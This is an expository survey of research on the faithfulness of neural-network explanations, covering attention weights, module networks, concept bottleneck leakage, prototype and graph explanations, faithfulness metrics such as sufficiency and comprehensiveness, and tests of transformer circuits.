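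The same effect appeared in real models. In Pythia-1b, a matching slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. That explanation is implausible, but the other case had seemed plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a "carry the one" variable. Swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should then change the answer from 91 to 81. A matching of the same type located such a variable and performed well on sums not used in training. Yet removing the two dimensions it had picked out lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model apparently doesn't rely on them to add, though other parts may have compensated.

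Ordinary rotations had failed to find the carry variable, so limiting the search to rotations would have avoided this mistake. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce false variables under stronger conditions. Their results suggest checking whether a proposed variable is necessary for the normal calculation, as well as whether changing it can change the output.

### Simpler explanations, or several

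If many explanations pass the tests, one could choose the simplest. This would rule out the codebook, but it doesn't always leave only one explanation. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring smaller circuits still left more than one. They also question whether an entirely different account should be rejected because it needs one more node.

Geiger and colleagues have a better argument for simplicity: simple algorithms tend to predict what a network will do in new cases. There is evidence that networks favour compact solutions when they learn to generalise. On this view, a match should be judged by how well it predicts new cases. Sutter and colleagues' flexible matchings did poorly on this test when the sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear matchings helped to predict how a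 model would handle altered versions of a task. The carry variable shows that success on new examples of the same kind is not enough, so the new cases must differ in some way that matters.

A less strict response is to accept several explanations. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues allow that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm that can be matched to it, however contrived the matching, because the matching tells people how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they don't accept that every such algorithm is a good explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise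 treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

Accepting several explanations is harder when they disagree about something that matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers circuits as evidence in documents for regulators. It varies seven defensible choices that researchers must make in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The physicists' comparison doesn't cover this case. A company could pick the analysis whose circuit looks best. *Position* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, someone who swaps values to find a circuit assumes that the circuit includes every path that matters and that the swaps don't switch on paths that are normally inactive.

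## Whether named parts do the jobs they are named for

A researcher who matches an algorithm to a finished network has to work out what the network's parts stand for. Designers of interpretable-by-design models label the parts before training, but they still have to check what the parts stand for, because a label only describes what the designers want a part to do. Training usually rewards correct final answers, which a network can produce with many different divisions of labour among its parts.

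Suppose a network has to report how many ears the dogs in a photograph have. Its designers give it one part named "count dogs" and another that doubles the result. For three dogs, "count dogs" should output 3, and the network answers 6. The network would do just as well if "count dogs" output 30 and the next part divided by 5, or if "count dogs" did the doubling itself and the next part passed on the 6. In general, for any reversible change of code r,

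second part(first part(x)) = second part(r⁻¹(r(first part(x))))

A network that applies an invertible transformation in its first part and undoes it in its second gives the same answers, and has the same loss, as one that does neither. A loss on the final answer therefore does not determine what the value passed between the parts means. Researchers have tested several designs to see whether the parts of trained networks do the jobs they are named for.

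### Attention weights

Before transformers took over, many language models read a text with an LSTM, a network that goes through the words in order and produces a list of numbers, called a state, for each one. An attention layer then gave every word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model made its prediction from

summary = sum of (weight × state)

Researchers often displayed attention weights as a heat map over the text and presented the map as the reason for the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this claim on texts ranging from film reviews to hospital records.

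Jain and Wallace first checked whether words with high attention weights were also important by other measures. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, and between attention and occlusion (removing one word at a time) about 0.30. Gradients and occlusion generally correlated more strongly with each other than attention did with either. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65.

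They then looked for different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output was 0.01 both times. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Word | Effect of its state on the score | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
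| waste | −4 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| was | −4 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| movie | −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weighted total | – | −3.85 | −3.85 |

The word "was" isn't negative, but an LSTM mixes information from the surrounding words into each state, so the state for "was" can be as negative as the state for "waste". For many texts in all their datasets, Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that barely changed the prediction. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

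Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's test was unfair because they had picked new attention weights for each text separately and left the rest of the model alone. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternative ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

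They proposed several checks. One was to see whether a model needs attention at all, by giving every word the same weight. On one set of news articles this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there proves very little. Another was to retrain the same model from different random starting weights, to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot. For the main test, they trained a complete second model to copy the original's predictions with different attention:

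loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

On film reviews, one model was as accurate as the original although its attention was very different. But its attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested for predictions equally close to the original's.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that sees every word in isolation. These are its F1 scores:

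| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly pick out informative words, and the alternative weights do this much less well, except for anaemia. This shows that the weights are useful to another network, but not that the LSTM model relied on "waste" rather than on nearby states that already contained the same information. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention, and they found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing. The weights describe how the model combines its states, but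 it is a mistake to label them "importance of this word", because a state contains information from more than its own word.

Later work did little to settle the dispute. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that researchers can't tell whether a second attention map is misleading or just another good explanation unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the method of training a second model failed to produce attention different from the first model's on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

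People still read attention as a reason for a model's output. Diederich uses a sentence about a neural network that detects something suspicious in a brain scan and triggers a safety alert. In the last layer of his constrained GPT-2, 58.4% of the attention from the final full stop goes to "The neural network", and he concludes that the model bases its safety decision mainly on those words. But the model was only predicting the next word, and he didn't change the attention to see whether the prediction depended on it. His penalty controls where attention falls, but it doesn't determine what the states at those positions contain.

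### Modules that find, filter and count

Neural module networks make a more specific promise than attention does, because each module has a named task. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether the modules carried out those tasks. Their networks had to judge whether a sentence was true of a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the layout was

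equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

One network correctly answered "false", but its find[dogs] module had missed one of the dogs. The module had apparently merged finding and filtering into one step, so anyone who trusted the layout would have misunderstood how the network reached its answer.

To measure this, experts marked the regions that each module should have selected in 536 examples. The faithfulness score below is an F1 score, which combines the share of a module's selected regions that were right with the share of the right regions that it selected. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the modules could only choose from regions that another program had proposed.

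| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness of modules |
|---|---|---|
| Counting module that sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module that ignores overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with find and filter trained on labelled regions first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

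Subramanian and colleagues gave every network the correct layouts, so errors in parsing the sentences can't explain the low scores. The most accurate module network was also the least faithful. Its counting module had access to the regions' visual features, so it could do some of the finding itself. In one case, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most regions, but the count module still produced the correct answer, three.

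A counting module that only adds up the probabilities from the find module can't compensate in this way, so training pushes find to select the right regions. But simple addition can count objects that aren't there. For example, 20 regions with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. The small counting module, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to ignore unlikely and overlapping regions.

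A module can also receive information that the layout assigns to another module. A language model's representation of each word depends on the words around it, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may already include "red", leaving nothing for filter[red] to add. In one network, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and the ones in the picture weren't. When Subramanian and colleagues hid the other words from the module, it found the llamas.

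All the changes together raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, still far below 0.89, and lowered accuracy by a modest 2.5 percentage points. Faithfulness also varied widely between objects, with scores of 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins. The more faithful image networks were no better at handling new kinds of sentence, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

Some modular networks have several interchangeable modules, none named for a task, and a router that learns which module to use for each input. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie studied these in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), using artificial data generated from known rules to see whether each module took over one rule. Networks given a perfect division of labour by the researchers had a clear advantage when there were many rules. Networks that learned the routing from the final answers fell short of this. Some of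 their modules went largely unused, and others handled a mixture of rules. One likely reason is that a module with a small early lead receives more examples, improves faster and then receives more still. A network with eight modules therefore doesn't necessarily have eight separate skills.

### Concept scores that contain more than the concept

In concept bottleneck models, a second loss compares the intermediate values with human-provided labels. This removes much, but not all, of the network's freedom to use those values for something other than the concepts they are named for.

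Suppose two equally common species of bird both have red wings, and the network gives the concept "wing is red" a score of 0.83 for one species and 0.87 for the other. A person reading either score would conclude that the wing is probably red. But the second step of the network can learn to tell the species apart by whether the score is above or below 0.85. In what researchers call leakage, the score provides one bit of information about the species that the concept itself doesn't, since both species have red wings.

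The concept loss barely penalizes a network for using slightly different scores to tell two species apart. With the squared-error loss from the knee example, a score of 0.87 gives a loss of 0.0169 and a score of 0.83 gives a loss of 0.0289. If the concept loss has a weight of 0.01, the difference adds only 0.00012 to the total loss.

Leakage also makes corrections risky. If an expert correctly confirms that the wing is red and changes the score from 0.83 to 1, the score crosses 0.85, and the network may then output the wrong species.

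Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found signs of leakage in networks that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. They limited each network to one of ten concepts and trained its two steps together. The typical error in the grade was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. An estimate of a concept shouldn't predict the grade better than the true value does unless it contains extra information. When they trained the two steps independently, the errors were 0.58 to 0.79, about what one would expect from the concept alone.

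Margeloiu and colleagues also used attribution methods to see which pixels affected each concept. The concept "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" didn't seem to depend on the leg, even in networks whose steps they had trained independently. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker, since the attribution methods may be at fault.

Leakage can occur even when the first step never sees the final labels, as in sequential training. This method, included in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, finishes training the concept network before training the second step on its scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested it on handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to say whether a digit was odd or even. They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the correct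 concept values were always "no" and a network given only those values could only guess. A network given the concept scores instead was right 69% of the time.

The scores worked because they varied slightly between images, even though the correct concept labels never changed. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "is a four" closely followed the main way the images differed, and that this feature alone could predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. A loss on the final answer is therefore not the only cause of leakage, since any score that can take many values for the same concept label can carry other information.

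An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the network had concepts for only two of them. It still ranked a yes case above a no case 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a network that used the true values of the two facts. Adding an unlabelled node for the third fact didn't reliably help, because the node often failed to learn that fact and sometimes contained information about the other two.

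### Similar patches and highlighted subgraphs

Prototype networks depend on a learned measure of similarity. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether this measure matches what people see as similar. By making small, deliberate changes to photographs, they got a network to match a prototype of a bird's head with a part of a bird that looks nothing like a head. Ordinary image compression, which people hardly notice, could also change the similarity scores.

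Deliberate changes of this kind fool most image networks, so the experiment reveals a general weakness, but that doesn't make the explanation reliable. "This part looks like that prototype" encourages people to use their own idea of resemblance, and the compression results suggest that the network's measure of similarity can differ from theirs even when nobody is trying to fool it.

Some graph neural networks are also presented as self-explaining. Along with a prediction, they highlight the part of the input graph that supposedly led to it, such as a group of atoms in a molecule. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by running each network on the highlighted part alone, which should give the same result if that part is enough for the prediction. The paper compared the highlighted part with a random part of the same size.

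The next table shows how often an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so lower numbers are better. GISST uses attention weights to select part of the graph, and the two versions of PIGNN compare the graph with prototypes.

| Network and task | Highlighted part only | Random part only |
|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, whether a molecule can enter the brain | 7% | 20% |
| GISST, same task | 29% | 21% |
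| PIGNN+T, whether a graph contains a house shape or a ring | 21% | 57% |
| PIGNN+P, same task | 59% | 50% |

The highlighted parts were sometimes much better than random ones, and sometimes no better, or even worse. For some networks, the results also varied widely from run to run, so small differences mean little. In the most striking case, PIGNN+P classified every test graph correctly on the task with houses and rings, where the shape alone determines the correct answer. But deleting the part it highlighted changed whether it was right in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for a random part, so the network wasn't using the part it highlighted.

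Christiansen and colleagues suggest that these explanations may be faithful at the level of concepts. A prototype network computes its answer from its prototypes, so a statement about which prototypes contributed is correct by construction. The errors may arise when the network translates the prototypes back into nodes and edges, because that translation is inexact. This is plausible, and Steerling-8B has a similar limit, since its exact arithmetic covers only the step after the concepts. But Christiansen and colleagues didn't test the suggestion. It also doesn't explain the poor results for GISST, which selects part of the graph directly, and faithfulness to concepts would be of little help to a chemist who wants to know which atoms mattered.

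### What fixes a meaning, and what it costs

The most direct way to make a part do its named job is to train it on examples of that job. Subramanian and colleagues did this with networks that answer questions about a passage of text. They used simple rules to work out which numbers and dates the modules should find, and added a loss for getting them wrong. Their measure of module error fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the networks answered questions slightly better than before. In a separate test, they trained networks on questions about the largest of several numbers and tested them on questions about the smallest. The extra training raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. Most of the extra work in this method is producing the labels, which takes much longer if a radiologist has to do it than if a simple rule can.

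It also helps to prevent the network from bypassing its named parts. The same question-answering networks could include a module that reads the answer straight from the passage, skipping the intended steps. Removing this module lowered the module error from 9.5 to 6.9, but also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8, because some questions needed steps that no named module could perform.

The simplest way to restrict concept scores is to round them. Both 0.83 and 0.87 become 1, and the difference between the two species disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy down to near 50% on tasks where the concepts carried no information about the answer, as it should. But a network with useful concepts also loses any accuracy that came from leakage, and rounding does not always prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues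 found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image, much as a series of yes/no questions can identify a person.

Two newer methods penalise the extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) requires the network's internal value to be predictable from the concept, as well as the concept from the value. Knowing only that the wing is red, nobody could predict whether the value will be 0.83 or 0.87, so this requirement pushes those values together. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds penalties that limit how much extra information the concepts encode, and reports less leakage on three image datasets for every type of model it tested. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) instead changes the second step. When leaked information was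 deliberately put into irrelevant concepts, its model selected those concepts much less often than a weighted sum did.

Measures of leakage have also become more precise. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines separate scores for extra information about the final answer and extra information about other concepts. But a network can score low without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once, and one scored almost zero on both measures because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

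Researchers disagree about whether they should remove all leakage. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) holds that extra information about the answer can be useful if designers control it well, while information about one concept in the score for another is always undesirable. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, goes further and argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some leakage. The aim should be to keep the extra information separate from the values that people correct. The proposed training method adds a third loss:

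total loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts + μ × error in the answer after correcting every concept

The third loss term trains the network to give good answers when an expert has set all the concepts to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga tested it on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 additional unlabelled values, and another used only the concepts, with its two steps trained independently. The model with unlabelled values identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the other, and its answers improved when experts' labels replaced its concept scores. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, compared with 2.0 without that term.

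This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections, but weaker evidence that people can still understand the model from its concepts. Small weights on the unlabelled values don't show that those values contribute little, because the values themselves can be large and 500 small contributions can add up. The gain of nearly 26 percentage points must also come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't contain.

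Espinosa Zarlenga replies that, with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a model that predicts only from rounded concepts. The listed concepts might not explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they would determine the model's predictions, including its mistakes. A user of the more accurate model gets better predictions and a partial account of each one, but can't tell from the concept scores alone which predictions depended mainly on the other 500 values.

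## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

An explanation that covers only part of a prediction can still be accurate about that part, but its accuracy has to be tested. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation makes sense can't test its faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. People's approval shows only that the explanation is plausible. Comparing explanations with reasons that people wrote down in advance has the same fault, because a model may make a mistake for reasons no person would give.

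An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, so they would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two qualities can differ. They trained three programs to play the survival game Crafter, rewarding one for finding diamonds and another for hoarding items, and penalising the third for attacking monsters. Language models then explained the programs' behaviour. To test each explanation, another language model used it to make five predictions about what the program would do if the situation changed. For example, if a program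 supposedly made a pickaxe to gather iron, it should do something else once the iron is gone. The researchers then edited the game and ran the program to check the predictions.

Explanations from a plain language model scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of their predictions came true. Asking for a general reflection on the draft raised this only to 18%, while checking the draft's claims by running the program raised it to 46%. These percentages are better for comparing methods than for judging any one of them, because each explanation was tested on different predictions, some harder than others.

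Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure faithfulness in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so there is always some input on which it fails. Knowing how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input is more useful than knowing that it sometimes fails. But existing tests depend on assumptions that may be false. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and networks A and B are a counterexample. Another is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest.

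### Removing features and keeping them

The usual tests for input explanations change the input and observe the model's score for the output being explained. Some explanations select a set of features as the reason for the output, called a rationale. Two common measures for rationales are

sufficiency = score for the full input − score with only the rationale

comprehensiveness = score for the full input − score without the rationale

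Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the features in the rationale are kept. Lower values are better, despite the name, because a good rationale can produce most of the score alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher values are better.

These two measures can conflict even for a very simple model:

score = 0.6 × max(x1, x2) + 0.4 × x3

Here max(x1, x2) is the larger of x1 and x2. For the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 1. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the results are:

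| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rationale x1 is better on sufficiency because it can supply more of the score than x3 can. The rationale x3 is better on comprehensiveness because x2 can take x1's place when x1 is removed. Both results are correct, so which feature "mattered more" depends on whether that means how much of the score a feature can supply or how much is lost without it.

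In the last row, the full input gets a perfect result on both measures, even though it explains nothing. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, therefore measures the size of an explanation as well as its faithfulness. It compared nine explanation methods and found no clear winner.

Attributions need a different test because they give each feature a number. Infidelity treats those numbers as predictions of how much the score will fall when the input changes:

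infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Lower infidelity is better, but the result depends on which changes the tester averages over, so the same measure can favour either of two methods. For one model and an input with three features, occlusion gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.4, while the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the tester removes one feature at a time, occlusion predicts every fall in the model's output exactly and has an infidelity of 0, compared with 0.06 for the Shapley values. If the tester removes all three features together, the output falls by 1. The Shapley values add up to 1, so their infidelity is 0, but the occlusion scores add up to only 0.4, which gives an infidelity of 0.36.

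Even the names of the measures are ambiguous. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses "sufficiency" for something else. Suppose a model classifies a photograph as savannah and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Sufficiency here is the share of all photographs containing zebras that the model classifies as savannah, so higher is better. This share depends on which photographs people give the model. An explanation of an animal recogniser can safely leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia, so someone who moves a system to a new place may have to retest its explanations.

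Dasgupta and colleagues pair this with consistency, which requires inputs with the same explanation to get the same prediction. They prove that Shapley-based explanations are perfectly consistent, because the scores add up to the output minus a fixed constant. But that guarantee concerns only the total, so it is little evidence that the method divided the credit correctly among the features.

### What a test has to assume

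Shanklin and colleagues examined eight published measures and found that each one involves three choices. A tester has to choose which inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into a single number. Five of the eight are enough to show the variety:

| Measure | Comparison | What counts in favour | How the results combine |
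|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | The predicted fall is close to the actual one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with higher attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked regions replaced, one more each time | The score falls | Average |
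| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high | One comparison |

They also built a four-feature model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. The model is fairly ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures conflict because the explanations are incomplete, rather than because some measures are bad or researchers disagree about what faithfulness is. A list of highlighted words could mean that the words were necessary for the model's output or that they were sufficient for it, and nobody can check the list's accuracy until someone specifies which is meant. The right test then depends on what people will use the explanation for.

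This seems right for the eight measures, which all judge an explanation only by the model's scores on different inputs. Networks A and B would get the same result on all eight. People who want explanatory faithfulness, where the steps must match as well as the outputs, disagree about what faithfulness means, and better inputs wouldn't settle that. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a disagreement is possible but limit their argument to tests of inputs and outputs.

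### Choosing reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues show how a particular use can narrow the choices with the example of Wells Fargo's proposal to choose the reasons in loan-refusal notices by their Shapley values. The bank would group related features into factors, such as credit history, and compare each applicant with an approved applicant.

The bank first has to choose an approved applicant for comparison. Its researchers illustrated the method with an imaginary person at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone who only just qualified. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and to help the applicant see where it fell short. The official guidance also supports this choice, because one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the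 passing score. The bank's method allows a comparison with someone who only just qualified.

Deciding how to treat factors that act together is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

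| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

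Ranking factors by the last column doesn't work in general either, because those numbers are occlusion scores. Two factors would both get zero if either alone were enough for a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes support a reference close to the approval threshold but don't settle how to rank factors that interact, so the bank would have to defend its ranking method separately.

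### Inputs the network has never seen

Removing a feature usually means putting something else in its place, such as a black square over part of a photograph. Suppose the score for "dog" falls when someone covers the dog's head. The network may have relied on the head, or the black square itself may have lowered the score because the training images contained none. Sufficiency tests are especially vulnerable to this problem because they often remove most of the input.

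In one of their tests, Rathee and colleagues fill the gaps with values drawn from the real data. This avoids obviously artificial values, but realistic values can still form combinations that never occur.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues retrained the network instead, in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They took the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, replaced them in every training and test image, and trained a new network on the altered images. The new network has seen these replacements during training, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the original pixels contained information it couldn't get elsewhere. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Some methods that combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much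 better.

ROAR solves one problem but creates another, because it tests a retrained network rather than the one the method explained. For example, the lender's data includes both annual salary and monthly take-home pay. If its model uses only salary, a faithful attribution ranks salary first. But after the tester removes salary and retrains, the new model can use take-home pay and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count a correct explanation as a failure. ROAR is therefore better evidence about where the useful information is in the data than about which information a particular model uses. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because their framework assumes a fixed model.

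Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, proposes training the model from the start on the kinds of input that the test will use. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires it to predict the effect of a change to within some tolerance ξ:

|actual change in the score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

A faithfulness test is valid only if the model's training prepared it for the kind of change the test makes. Steerling was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word produces the kind of input it was trained on. A change to a concept is valid if it keeps the concept's activation within the range that occurs in practice.

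Andreas Madsen, one of the Guide Labs authors, had helped develop this idea earlier. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, a 2024 paper he wrote with other colleagues, argues that researchers shouldn't have to choose between explaining finished models and restricting models to readable architectures. They could instead build models whose explanations are easy to test, or train models so that their explanations become faithful. Madsen and colleagues cite a method from the same year that masks words while fine-tuning an existing model, and they extend it to initial training.

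This handles the problem of unfamiliar inputs well, and it avoids ROAR's problem because the tested model is also the one in use. But the tester still has to choose comparisons. Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as the fall in the score when that word is masked, so a test that masks one word at a time automatically agrees with the attributions. Like other occlusion scores, these attributions can still be badly wrong about the effect of masking two words together when either can substitute for the other.

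Masking a word also tests something different from deleting it. Masking "not" in "not good" shows what the model predicts when that word is hidden, while deleting "not" shows what it predicts for a different sentence. Either comparison could be right, depending on what people want to know.

Agreement and validity don't detect leakage either. If a concept called "sports" also contains information about gender, the attribution can still perfectly predict the effect of changing that concept. Madsen and colleagues therefore set separate conditions for whether the names are accurate and how much of the prediction the named parts cover.

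### Three tests for a circuit

Researchers test circuits by changing parts of the network instead of parts of the input. Wang and colleagues did this for the 26 attention heads that help GPT-2 small choose "Mary" over "John". Let F(M) be the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong names for the full model M. F(C) is the same difference when only the circuit C runs normally and every other head has its average value from the contrasting prompts. They used three criteria:

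- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large.

Completeness and minimality are necessary because networks often contain backups. If a model has two identical circuits that can each do the whole task, a researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful circuit. But removing that circuit's parts from both the circuit and the model leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model can still do the task with the other copy. This large difference shows that the circuit is incomplete. Including both copies fixes this, but then removing a part from one copy may change nothing. The minimality test therefore removes the other copy first, so that removing the part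 has a visible effect.

The results for the 26 heads were mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A difference of 0.46 from the model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance |
| Completeness, removing random sets or whole classes of heads | Small differences |
| Completeness, searching for the worst sets to remove | Differences of up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Every head can change the result by at least 1% of the model's 3.56 |

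The 3.09 is a serious failure, since it is almost as large as the effect the circuit is supposed to explain. The sets behind it mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what most of them had in common. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name mover heads. Its difference from the model was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was at least as good as the full circuit. But it left out heads that the model uses, and it clearly failed the completeness test.

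*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns similar ideas into formal tests of several published circuits. An ideal circuit should perform as well as the full model and have no redundant edges, and removing it should eliminate the model's ability to do the task. A circuit that continues repeated patterns in text passed two of the three strict tests. Another, which fills in the names of a Python function's arguments in its documentation, passed the test for redundant edges.

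### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices in such a test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to substitute for the original, and whether to substitute it at every word. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

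They re-tested the same circuit while varying these choices. Ablating a node changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later part receives. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. Replacing values with those from a single contrasting prompt gave lower scores than using averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every word also lowered the scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at the specified words, gave a typical score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less, or included different edges, if they had used another version of the test.

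The order of the arithmetic matters too. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Model's score difference | Circuit's score difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.75 | 137.5% |

Dividing the average differences gives 2.75 ÷ 3.25, or about 85%, while averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the average differences. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

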